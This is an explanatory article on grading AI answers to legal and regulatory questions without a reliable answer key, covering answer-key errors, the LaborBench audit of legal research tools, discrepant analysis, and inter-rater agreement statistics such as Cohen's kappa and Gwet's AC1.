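# Grading AI answers to legal and regulatory questions without a reliable answer key

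## Why legal answers are hard to grade

Lawyers, officials and members of the public now ask AI systems legal questions, and companies sell products for this purpose. To find out how good such a system is, a tester collects questions, records the system's answers and has a *grader* score them. The grader is either a person or a language model, which is then called an *AI judge*. Ideally the grader compares each answer with the *ground truth*, the correct answer to the question. The ground truth is easy to obtain in arithmetic, but in law it may be in a state code that nobody on the team has read, competent lawyers may disagree about it, or no court may have settled the question yet. The tester actually has an *answer key*, the set of answers that the test treats as correct, and it can contain errors.

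A test's results depend on how it is built. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *There is no free benchmark* that academics found a Thomson Reuters research tool made up facts or law on 33% of their test questions. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check because the company did not publish its questions.

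### Where a legal answer comes from

Most of the examples below come from the United States, where the law consists of constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies issue regulations, and judges make law by deciding cases, as UC Law SF's *Academic Success Resources for Students* explains. Textbooks and commentaries can persuade a court but never bind it.

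Agencies also publish guidance explaining how they interpret a statute or plan to use their discretion. Guidance does not have the force of law (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Use of Guidance Documents*, 2021), but it can contain the rule that applies in practice. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research tools on state unemployment insurance. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model first searches a body of documents and then answers from what it finds.) The paper found that in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule that lets a claimant look only for part-time work is in regulations or agency policy. A tool that searches only statutes will miss it.

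Legal authority also applies only within its jurisdiction. Alabama, for example, has a statute that lets the state take overpaid food assistance out of a person's unemployment benefits, but Alaska does not. Even federal law varies by region. Twelve regional courts of appeals sit between the federal trial courts and the Supreme Court, and a published decision by one of them binds trial courts only in its own territory, called a circuit. The Supreme Court could in principle impose one answer everywhere, but it decided only 68 argued cases in each of its last two terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). The regional courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in fiscal year 2025.

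Graders also have to check whether a quoted rule still applies. Vermont's code still contains a test for extended unemployment benefits that required a worker's total wages to be at least one and a half times their wages in their highest-paid quarter. That test covers only benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, and the next paragraph of the same section replaces it. Someone who stops reading before that paragraph could quote the current code accurately but give a rule that lapsed decades ago.

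A legal question has a definite answer only after someone specifies the jurisdiction, the date and the kinds of source that count. Finding that answer is a separate task, and there is a lot of law to search. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) collected 1.8 million sections of statutes from all 50 states and 2.2 million sections of regulations from 45 states.

### What a grader does with an answer

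A grader with an answer key checks whether the answer matches it, which is quick and suits questions that call for a yes or no, a number or a citation. Longer answers usually need a *rubric*, a list of criteria written in advance, each worth points. A rubric for the Alaska question might give one point for concluding that the state lacks the power and another for explaining why a statute on child support does not grant it.

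In a *side-by-side comparison*, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one without an answer key. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had sixteen contract law professors make 2,918 such choices between anonymous answers, some written by their peers and some by language models. The professors had to pick the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. When choosing between a peer's answer and a model's, they picked the model's about three times in four. The method suits a field in which opposite conclusions can both be well argued, but it shows only which answer the grader preferred, so one answer still wins when both are wrong.

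Answer keys, comparisons between two answers, and rubrics all need somebody who knows the law, but at different stages. Whoever writes an answer key needs that knowledge before the test starts, while a grader comparing two answers needs it during grading. A rubric requires some legal knowledge from the person who writes it and some from the person who applies it. Most existing tests tend to use answer keys. In *LegalBench2*, Guha objects that these tests treat legal answers as simply correct or incorrect, when much legal work is better or worse and experts may reasonably disagree about which work is better.

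### Four kinds of question

A *settled* question has an answer that lawyers know and can easily find. For example, under the federal appellate rules, the loser of a federal civil case between private parties ordinarily has 30 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal.

An *obscure* question has an answer that is just as firm, but in a place where few people look. For example, section 21A-6-17 of the West Virginia code lets the state withhold part of a person's unemployment benefits to recover overpaid food stamps. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor, who compile the standard comparison of state unemployment laws, missed this provision. Afane and colleagues confirmed it only after an AI research tool had flagged it.

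A *contested* question is one on which competent lawyers disagree. For example, the Congressional Research Service reported that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disagreed with the Sixth Circuit by holding that the Constitution gives Congress more power over foreign commerce than over commerce among the states. Lawyers call this a circuit split. The Service's July 2026 report lists 97 splits that arose or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved; an earlier edition, *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*, listed 106. Whether a question is contested can therefore change between the day a tester writes it and the day a grader scores it. It also depends on place. The commerce question is settled for a trial judge in the Third Circuit, who must follow that circuit's ruling, but it remains contested in a circuit that has never ruled on it.

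Researchers can find contested legal questions in bulk by looking for appeals where at least one judge dissented. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, call a question hard when competent experts are likely to disagree on it, and they took their fifteen hard questions from such appeals. A dissent is a sensible marker because it shows that the question was contested when the lawyers argued it. But once the court has ruled, the majority's answer usually becomes the law in that jurisdiction, so the question may no longer be contested when an AI system answers it.

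An *open* question is one that no authority has decided. Lawyers call a court case that raises one a case of first impression. New statutes raise many open questions. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate students' work as high-risk, but makes an exception for some that perform only a "preparatory task" for a human assessor. One open question is whether this exception covers a program that proposes an exam grade for a professor to approve. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) thinks it unlikely. The duties for these high-risk systems do not start until December 2, 2027, however, so courts have had little occasion to decide.

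The professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues used a single label for questions with "no or conflicting authority", which groups contested questions with open ones. Separating them helps with grading. A good answer to a contested question can cite decisions on each side, and a grader can look them up. An open question has no authority directly on point, so the grader should be suspicious of a citation that appears to settle it.

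### An unknown answer and a missing one

A grader may be unable to tell whether an answer is right for either of two reasons. The question may be obscure, with an answer the grader does not know. More time, access to the code, or a specialist in that state's law can help. Or the question may be contested or open, in which case lawyers do not agree on an answer, or even on whether one answer is right. More research will only describe that disagreement more exactly, so the scoring has to allow for more than one acceptable conclusion.

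Using the remedy for one problem on the other leads to wrong grades. If two graders disagree about West Virginia and the tester concludes that the law is unclear and accepts both answers, a plain error earns full marks. If the tester assumes that more research will settle the foreign commerce question, finds the Third Circuit's opinion, and enters it in the key as the answer for the whole country, every answer that follows the Sixth Circuit counts as a mistake. German examination law forbids the equivalent of this second error in law exams. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though the candidate may still get fewer points for arguing it less well.

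A tester cannot tell from disagreement among graders alone what caused it. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), legal experts looked for implicit citations in French court decisions. Of their disagreements, 43% involved the boundary between fact and law. This is consistent with the law being ambiguous there, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. A loosely worded question can also make graders disagree. If it does not say whether an expired rule still in the code counts, two graders who both know the Vermont section well may give opposite marks.

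### Ten minutes and no database

Afane and colleagues reproduce an answer that would be hard for a competent lawyer from another state to grade in ten minutes without an answer key or a legal database. They asked Westlaw AI, a commercial research tool, whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food assistance from unemployment benefits. The tool answered "TRUE" and gave four numbered reasons, each with a citation. Three cited statutes on child support deductions, reciprocal arrangements with other states and federal agencies, and recovering improperly paid unemployment benefits. The other cited a regulation on collecting overpaid food assistance.

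| What the grader needs to know | From the answer alone | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it respond to the question? | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| Do the reasons, as stated, add up to the conclusion? | Doubtful: none of the four describes the power in question | Careful reading |
| Do the four provisions exist? | Cannot tell | Looking up each citation |
| Do they contain what the answer attributes to them? | Cannot tell | Reading their text |
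| Are they still in force? | Cannot tell | The current code and its amendment history |
| Does some other Alaska provision grant the power? | Cannot tell | A search of the whole code and the regulations |
| Do lawyers dispute the point? | Cannot tell | A search for court decisions, or a specialist |

The correct answer is "false". The child support statute covers only child support, the reciprocal arrangements concern unemployment programs dealing with one another, and the other two provisions each recover money within a single program. An alert grader could suspect this within the ten minutes from the answer's own description of its first statute as a child support law. Looking up the citations would test the answer's *groundedness*, meaning whether each source exists and supports the statement it is cited for. The answer would fail that test, but the grader still wouldn't know whether Alaska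 has the power, because the tool might have failed to cite the right provision. To mark "true" as wrong, someone has to establish that no such provision exists anywhere in Alaska law.

The look of an answer does not help much either. The tool answered "true" for both Alaska and Alabama and added irrelevant provisions each time, but only the Alabama answer was right. Across the states, it reported this power in 21 places where the Labor Department's compilation showed none, and 20 of those reports were wrong. In a survey of statutes, reporting a rule where none exists is a *false positive*. A grader who marks the Alaska answer correct makes the same kind of error.

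Good prose can sway more expert graders too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the Polish exam for a public procurement appeals body. The examining committee at first shared the impression that the models' draft judgments were legally valid, but then gave every model zero points for the legal provisions used.

Ten minutes is also very little compared with the time professionals spend on this work. According to Hariri and Ho, about six Labor Department lawyers spend roughly six months on each edition of their comparison. At 160 hours a month, that is some 5,800 hours if they work on nothing else. Hariri and Ho drew 3,700 questions and answers from the comparison, which works out to about an hour and a half per answer. The lawyers are specialists and had the codes open in front of them, but they still missed West Virginia.

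A tester who cannot spend that much time on every answer has to prioritize, starting with building the answer key and checking it against the law. The next step is to choose graders, measure how much they agree, and separate their mistakes from real legal disputes. Whether people or AI judges do the grading, the tester then scores the answers, checks their sources, and guards against confident wrong answers. Finally, the tester corrects the score for remaining errors and decides what conclusions it can support.

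## Building an answer key and checking it against the law

Testers usually take their answers from lawyers who labelled the questions, professors who set an exam, an agency that compared state laws, or courts that decided the cases, rather than writing an answer key from scratch. Each source introduces a different kind of error.

### Labels, exams and official tables

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the best-known legal benchmark, uses expert labels and has 162 tasks by Hariri and Ho's count. Experts can mislabel questions, but a correct label can also become unusable if information is lost when a question is reused. Some LegalBench tasks reuse SARA, an older collection of tax cases that came with the statute needed to solve them. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, traced one of these questions to its origin and found that LegalBench had kept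 the answer but dropped the tax-rate schedule from the accompanying text. The label is still correct, but nobody could work it out from the text the model is given, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of poor legal reasoning.

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 law exams held at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023. It has 2,841 open questions with professors' reference answers and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. A professor's answer is about as careful a key as a tester can get for free, but it reflects the law on the day of the exam, which for some questions is now ten years ago. It also follows one professor's reasoning. Fan and colleagues tuned their AI judge to check how closely an answer follows the structure of the professor's, so a sound answer with different reasoning may lose points.

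The multiple-choice questions carry a different risk, because a professor's mistake about one statement can be repeated in several questions. The original exams contained only 761 multiple-choice and true/false questions. The researchers split these into single statements and recombined the statements at random to make the 4,696 multiple-choice questions.

Hariri and Ho built the LaborBench benchmark from the 2023 edition of the Labor Department's comparison of state unemployment laws. Many of the benchmark's yes/no answers depend on an inference that the department's lawyers never made. For example, one of the department's tables lists the states that define "employer" differently from federal law. Hariri and Ho turned it into a question about every state and entered "false" for each state missing from the table, such as Alabama. That inference is sound if the lawyers read Alabama's definition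 and found no difference, but the key would also have "false" if they had overlooked one. The department has not released its citations, so the only way to find out is to search the Alabama code.

Such errors tend to spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists three recurring causes of wrong labels. One is inherited mistakes, where benchmark builders treat a previously published answer as settled and copy it, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

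### Why a court's decision makes a poor key

A court decision is authoritative about what that court decided, but a tester who uses case outcomes as an answer key usually wants to know what result the law requires on those facts. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, explain why the two can differ. People's interventions, such as a settlement or a decision not to appeal, often determine the recorded outcome, and nobody can know what it would have been otherwise, a problem they call *label indeterminacy*.

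If the parties settle, no court rules. Leaving settled cases out makes the answer key unrepresentative, because parties do not settle at random. If the losing side doesn't appeal, the record shows a final decision that a higher court might have reversed.

Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters using judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases there, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose rulings are final. The researchers collected 5,902 Chamber judgments and 191 Grand Chamber judgments on the right to a fair trial, and trained a text classifier to predict from the facts whether the court found a violation. They treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and tried nine ways of labelling the Chamber cases. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

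Classifiers trained on the Chamber's verdicts scored 14 on Chamber test cases and −5 on Grand Chamber ones. Classifiers trained only on Grand Chamber cases, weighted to resemble the Chamber's caseload, scored 1 on Chamber test cases and 23 on Grand Chamber ones. The individual scores are unreliable because the Grand Chamber test set had only 34 cases and scores varied widely between training runs. Even so, the ranking of the two approaches reverses depending on whether the Chamber's or the Grand Chamber's verdicts are used as the answer key.

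Sometimes the intervention produces the outcome directly. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases labelled by whether the defendant failed to appear in court. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, because the rest were in jail. An answer key made from the cases where bail was denied would mark almost every prediction of failure to appear as wrong, however well founded.

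This problem is separate from that of contested questions, because lawyers may agree completely about the law and still not know how a settled lawsuit would have ended. The practical remedy is to ask a narrower question, such as "What did the Third Circuit hold about foreign commerce?", which has a firm answer that a grader can look up. The fact that one side won a case does not give the grader a firm answer to "Who should have won?"

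### How much of the gap to 100% could be in the key

The company Vals AI runs a public ranking of models on LegalBench. On October 1, 2026, its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 86.02%, so more than a year of rapid progress in AI has added about two and a half points. Wrong labels would produce a plateau like this, because a model cannot overcome them by getting better at law, but so would badly worded or genuinely difficult questions.

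Without an audit of the whole key, we can only guess how the missing 11.4 points divide. Some of the loss may come from the scoring software. LegalBench's published scorer for one SARA task, which asks for an amount of tax, deletes decimal points before converting the answer to a number. If a model answered $259,487.13 and the key had $259,487, the scorer graded the answer as about $26 million. When Xiao and Cai fixed the scorer without changing the answers or the key, the share of answers accepted on the task's 96 cases rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. But if all 162 tasks count equally, an 80-point gain on one task raises the overall score by only about half a point, and Vals AI may use a different scorer.

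Audits of other benchmarks suggest that errors in the key could account for much more. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures for image-recognition models, and found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on pictures with suspect labels. In the LaborBench audit described below, about half of the best system's apparent errors were errors in the key. If LegalBench resembled either of these, errors in the key would explain five or six of the missing 11.4 points. The analogy is loose, because labeling pictures differs from interpreting statutes and LaborBench has a special weakness in treating a state's absence from a table as a "false". But even a much lower error rate in the key would far exceed the quarter of a point between first and third place.

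The gap also leaves out cases where a model makes the same mistake as the key and earns a point it should have lost.

### The LaborBench audit

Afane and colleagues tested three research tools, Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI and STARA, on 1,647 yes/no questions from LaborBench. The first two are commercial products, and their makers advertise quick surveys of the law in all fifty states. STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, is an academic tool that some of the researchers had helped develop. It splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on, narrows the set with a keyword filter, and has a language model decide which of the remaining provisions answer the question.

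| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Answers of "true" where the key has "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
| STARA after the audit | 92% | 94% | 89% | 46 |

*Precision* is the share of a tool's "true" answers that match the key, and *recall* is the share of the key's "true" items that the tool found. Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions in the key. Westlaw AI found nearly all of them, largely because it answered "true" so often.

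The researchers began to doubt the key when they looked at self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA had listed five states that the Labor Department's table did not include, and the statutes showed that STARA was right about all five. The researchers then checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the state codes. STARA was right in 135 cases. In 44 it had misread the law, and in two it had cited the wrong state's provisions. Counting the 135 right answers, 8.2% of the 1,647 questions, as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

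On the question about overpaid food stamps, STARA answered "true" for West Virginia and Michigan, while the key had "false" for both. For West Virginia, STARA had found the provision that the federal lawyers missed. For Michigan, it relied on section 421.11, which lets the state share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp program. That section mentions the right agencies and program but does not authorize any deductions, so the key was correct.

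Some of the 135 verdicts are less clear-cut than West Virginia's. The auditors credited STARA with finding that Missouri offers an alternative way of counting a worker's past wages. The statute does describe one, but it also contains conditions tied to the federal stimulus act of 2009, so a careful lawyer would check whether the provision still operates. The omissions also cluster on particular questions. For one about retirement payments, the audit lists sixteen states that the department left out. The department's specialists may have overlooked all sixteen, or they may have used a narrower category than the one in the benchmark's question. If they used a narrower category, the table was correct and the error came from converting it into yes/no questions.

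Many of the 44 misreadings raise a similar doubt, this time in STARA's favor. The question about how states calculate weekly benefits did not specify whether expired rules count, which one more sentence would have settled. STARA answered that, for claims filed before July 2012, Indiana "historically used a high quarter method", which is based on the worker's best-paid quarter. It also reported a Michigan method that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The auditors marked both answers wrong, although both rules are still printed in the codes and STARA gave the dates correctly.

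Afane and colleagues also checked whether the commercial tools gave the same answer twice. Lexis+ AI lets a user survey all the states at once or pick up to three. The researchers asked it 24 questions about who is excluded from unemployment insurance, using both options.

| Exclusion in question | Questions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 8 | 1 |
| National Guard members | 8 | 7 |
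| Policymaking and advisory positions | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 12 |

Its accuracy was 66% (16 of 24) in the full survey and 83% (20 of 24) with three states at a time, so eight of the twelve changes must have been from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The main comparison used the full survey. The researchers report that overall accuracy was similar in the two modes, but on a small set of questions the choice of mode can matter more than the choice of product. Westlaw AI was perfectly consistent because it answered "true" all 48 times, but it was wrong on seven of the 24 questions.

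### What the audit could not find

The audit followed up disagreements. From the table's percentages one can reconstruct roughly how STARA's answers compared with the key:

| | Key has "true" | Key has "false" |
|---|---|---|
| STARA answered "true" | about 570 | 181 |
| STARA answered "false" | about 85 | about 810 |

(The paper's text counts 69 misses in the lower left cell, but only a figure near 85 fits the published recall and the corrected accuracy of 92%.) The researchers checked all 181 answers in the upper right cell and looked for patterns in the misses. They did not systematically recheck the 1,380 or so answers on which STARA and the key agreed, and they counted all of them as right in the corrected score. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that some states may have provisions that both STARA and the department missed.

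Medical researchers know this procedure as *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. They often have to evaluate a new test for a disease against an older test that makes mistakes of its own. For a time, a popular solution was to run a third, better test on the patients for whom the first two disagreed, and to correct the results accordingly. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, with an invented example of 220 patients:

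| New test | Old test | Patients | Of these, actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Suppose the researchers retest only the nine disagreements. The new test was right about eight of them, so they move those eight into the "agree" column and report 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But the last column shows that both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on, and nobody retested those seven. The new test was right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, so in this example the uncorrected 95.9% was much closer to the truth.

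A more serious problem is that retesting only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but can never turn an agreement into a disagreement. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to settle the disputed cases would raise the score. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

STARA's 92% may still be closer to the truth than its 83%. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) showed that the corrected figure is always higher, but that either figure can be more accurate. LaborBench had many disputed answers, and the key was wrong about roughly three quarters of them, so 83% is very probably too low, but it is unclear how much too high 92% is.

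STARA found 87% of the provisions that the department's lawyers had listed. If it was equally good at finding the ones they had missed, then the 135 it found are 87% of about 155, and roughly 20 omissions remain among the 810 answers where both STARA and the lawyers had "false". Counting those as errors would lower the score to about 91%. The true number of omissions is probably larger, because provisions that the lawyers missed were likely to be hard for STARA to find too. Afane and colleagues suspect that the lawyers missed provisions with unusual wording, which keyword searches fail to catch. They also blame unusual wording for many of STARA's own misses, since its keyword filter removed such provisions before the language model saw them.

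A correct answer in the key can hide faulty reasoning. Xiao and Cai describe a program that produced the reference answer to a tax question about a woman and her dependent father. It counted the father's $2,000 exemption twice and omitted hers, so its total of $4,000 was still correct.

The audit also makes the comparison between products harder to read. Against the original key, STARA has 83%, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%, and those figures share the same flaws. The 92% has no counterpart, because the researchers did not publish scores for the other two against the corrected key. Doing so would need no further legal research. Had Westlaw AI answered "true" on all 135 corrected items, its accuracy would rise by eight points to about 66%. Lexis+ AI could gain at most about four points, because it had only 97 apparent false positives to begin with, and it could lose up to eight if it had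 answered "false" on all 135. (These limits assume that each tool answered all 1,647 questions.)

Even then STARA would keep an advantage, because the auditors looked for omissions only where STARA had pointed to them. They did this because reviewing all 596 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives would have taken very long, and only 5 of the 47 from three sample questions turned out to be correct. On a fourth question, however, 6 of 21 were correct. STARA's lead is too large for any of this to overturn, but its size is uncertain. Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other two received.

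Medical journals offer a model for reporting such results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which tested a product for detecting infected joints, investigated the disagreements between the product and the comparison test and reported the findings, but left the original score unchanged. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that researchers without a reliable reference report "agreement" with the comparison test, because a term like "accuracy" would overstate the result. By that standard, STARA's 83% is its agreement with the Labor Department's tables, and the 135 omissions are a valuable finding to report next to it.

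### How to audit a key

A tester can prevent many of these problems while writing the questions. Besides the jurisdiction, the date and the kinds of source that count, each item should specify whether an expired rule or a narrow exception makes the answer "true". Each answer then needs an authority that somebody else can look up. This is harder for "false", since there is no provision to cite, so the key should record the search instead. For the food stamp question, two entries might look like this:

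| | West Virginia | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the state deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits? | The same |
| Date | The day the reviewer read the code | The same |
| Sources that count | Statutes and regulations in force; expired provisions do not count | The same |
| Answer | True | False |
| Authority | W. Va. Code § 21A-6-17 | None found |
| Search record | Not needed | Titles and search terms used; § 23.20.401 considered and rejected because it covers only child support |

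Some checks take almost no effort. The tester can run the key's own answers through the scorer, in several formats, to see whether it accepts them. This would have exposed the deleted decimal points in LegalBench and a second fault in the same scorer, which rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. Searching for identical questions with different answers is just as easy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of such questions in PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark on whether AI agents follow written policies.

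Reviewers then have to read the law again, and they should not see the key's answer or any system's answer. Ideally, they did not build any of the systems. Checking every disagreement is worthwhile because most errors in the key will turn up there, but reviewers must also check a random sample of the agreements. On LaborBench, they might draw 200 of the 1,380 agreements. If four of the 200 were wrong, that would suggest about 28 wrong answers among all the agreements, and STARA's corrected accuracy would be about 90% instead of 92%. With a sample that small, the plausible range for that accuracy is about 88% to 91.5%. A later section gives the general formulas.

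The sample should include plenty of items where both the system and the key have "false", since an overlooked provision can make both wrong. These items take the longest to check because a reviewer has to search the code again, whereas an agreed "true" usually comes with a citation that can be read in minutes. The Labor Department's own work seems to take an hour and a half per answer, and at that rate 200 agreed "false" answers would take about 300 hours. Spreading the sample over the four cells of the table can reduce the work. In a worked example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 rechecks chosen this way gave as precise a result as about 1,450 chosen without sorting by cell.

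A tester who mainly wants to compare several products can use a simpler design. The tester draws items at random without regard to anyone's answers, has reviewers establish the law for each, and scores every product on that sample. This way, no product gains an advantage because auditors chose to investigate its disagreements. With 300 items, the margin of error is about three percentage points for a product scoring near 92% and between five and six for one near 60%.

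When an audit changes the key, the tester should publish the old and new versions with the reason for each change, and rescore every system against the new one. The tester can reuse old responses if only the answer or the scorer changed. If the wording of the question changed, for instance to exclude expired rules, the systems have to answer it again. Reviewers will also be unable to agree on some items even after consulting the statute. The tester should not put those items back in the key as plain "true" or "false" before finding out why the reviewers disagree.

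## Measuring how far expert graders agree

Two lawyers who read the same statute and the same AI answer may still mark the answer differently. A tester has to find out how often this happens before relying on anyone's marks, so at least two people must independently grade some of the same answers. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which their marks match. There are several ways to calculate it, and two accepted statistics can give values as different as 0.29 and 0.91 for the same set of marks.

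### Choosing and training graders

A grader has to know how to search Alaska's code and regulations to mark the food stamp answer wrong with confidence. The tester should therefore match graders to questions by field of law and jurisdiction. The tester should prefer people who have handled such cases when the rule is in agency policy.

Suitable graders are scarce. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, say their graders needed legal expertise, familiarity with the concepts they were marking, a grasp of the guidelines, and time. Few people meet all four conditions, and the eight graders in the study were third-year law students. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, looked for experts on the EU's AI Act and found so few with time to spare that they accepted people with general legal training, though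 all six recruits named regulation as a specialism. Such compromises are reasonable if the tester discloses them. According to van Dijck and colleagues, many papers on legal data sets disclose little more than that a legal expert did the marking.

Graders then need practice on answers that are not part of the test. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts with PhDs in tax law assessed what a language model had extracted from Italian tax judgments. They first read ten judgments together and agreed on a scoring scheme. Then they graded ten more separately, compared their marks, and used the remaining differences to write the final guidelines. The students in the EU study trained for four to eight hours a week over three months, in more than ten rounds, which was longer than the 30 to 50 hours each of them later spent marking.

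In the first of those rounds, students also made many more mistakes when they had to look for every category at once, so the researchers gave each group only a few. Someone testing AI answers could similarly have graders judge the legal conclusions in one pass and the citations in another.

### How many graders should see each answer

A tester can't measure agreement if only one expert grades each answer. The remedy that takes the least work is to have more than one expert grade a shared sample of the answers. Piccioli and colleagues had their two experts grade the same 20 judgments and split another 30 between them, which took 70 gradings instead of the 100 needed for both to grade all 50. The tester should draw the shared answers at random and not tell the graders which ones they are, because they might take more care over them.

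A third grader makes it possible to combine marks sensibly. Marino and colleagues had three of their six experts score each document and used the middle score. If the graders' errors are unrelated, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts how much it helps to average their scores. When a single grader's scores have reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

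With r = 0.65, the average of three graders has a reliability of about 0.85, and the average of five about 0.90. Because the gain shrinks quickly, the money for a fourth and fifth grader is usually better spent on grading more answers or hiring a specialist. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the graders share.

### Allowing for chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement can be luck. If two people each mark 94 of 100 answers correct without reading any of them, they will agree on about 89.

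*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. To find E, imagine that each grader keeps the same proportions of "correct" and "wrong" but hands out the marks at random. If one grader marks a share p of the answers correct and the other a share q, then

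E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, puts a different E into the same first formula. With m for the average of p and q,

E = 2m(1 − m)

With more than two possible marks, Gwet's E is the sum of m(1 − m) over all of them, divided by one less than the number of possible marks. Gwet reasoned that graders guess only on answers they find hard, and that they probably guessed little when nearly all the marks are the same. As marks become more lopsided, Cohen's E rises from 0.5 towards 1, while Gwet's falls from 0.5 towards 0.

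### When nearly every answer gets the same mark

Suppose two graders mark 100 answers from a strong system and 100 from a mediocre one:

| | Strong system | Mediocre system |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it correct | 90 | 46 |
| Both mark it wrong | 2 | 46 |
| They split, four each way | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| When one grader marks an answer wrong, the other agrees | 2 times in 6 | 46 times in 50 |

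For the strong system, each grader marks 94 answers correct. Cohen's E is therefore 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Gwet's E is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. For the mediocre system, both values of E are 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are equal.

AC1 is high for the strong system because the graders rarely disagree. Kappa is low because they disagree about most of the answers that at least one of them marked wrong. If the purpose of grading is to catch wrong answers, this disagreement matters more than the high overall agreement, but AC1 does not reflect it. If the graders had both marked 92 answers correct and split on the other eight, they would never have agreed that an answer was wrong, yet AC1 would still have been 0.91, while kappa would have been −0.04.

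Kappa is unreliable when most answers get the same mark, because it then depends on a handful of answers. Suppose the graders had agreed that two of the eight disputed answers were wrong, one that only the first grader had marked wrong and one that only the second had. Kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 is about −0.07 to 0.65, much wider than the interval of 0.73 to 0.95 for the 0.84.

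For the mediocre system, percent agreement and kappa with its interval are enough. For the strong system, the tester should publish the counts, percent agreement, both statistics, and how often the graders agreed on wrong answers. It also helps to have the graders grade an extra batch with more errors, perhaps from a weaker system, and to report that batch separately.

Two recent legal studies show how much the choice of agreement measure matters. In the Italian tax study, experts scored 28 legal issues on nine qualities from 1 to 5 and gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. Their agreement was between 0.93 and 1.00 on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores. Weighted kappa, which also gives partial credit for near misses, fell as low as −0.11 on the same scores. Piccioli and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the lopsided scores and consider AC2 the more faithful measure.

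The lowest kappa was for the form of the model's summaries, meaning their readability and legal terminology. The published averages imply that one expert gave a 4 to four of the 28 summaries, the other gave a 4 to two, and all the other scores were 5s. No summary got a 4 from both experts. They clearly agreed that the summaries were well written, but their scores give no evidence that they could agree on which ones were weaker. The AC2 for form was still 0.98, partly because its weights give two scores one point apart 94% of the credit for an exact match.

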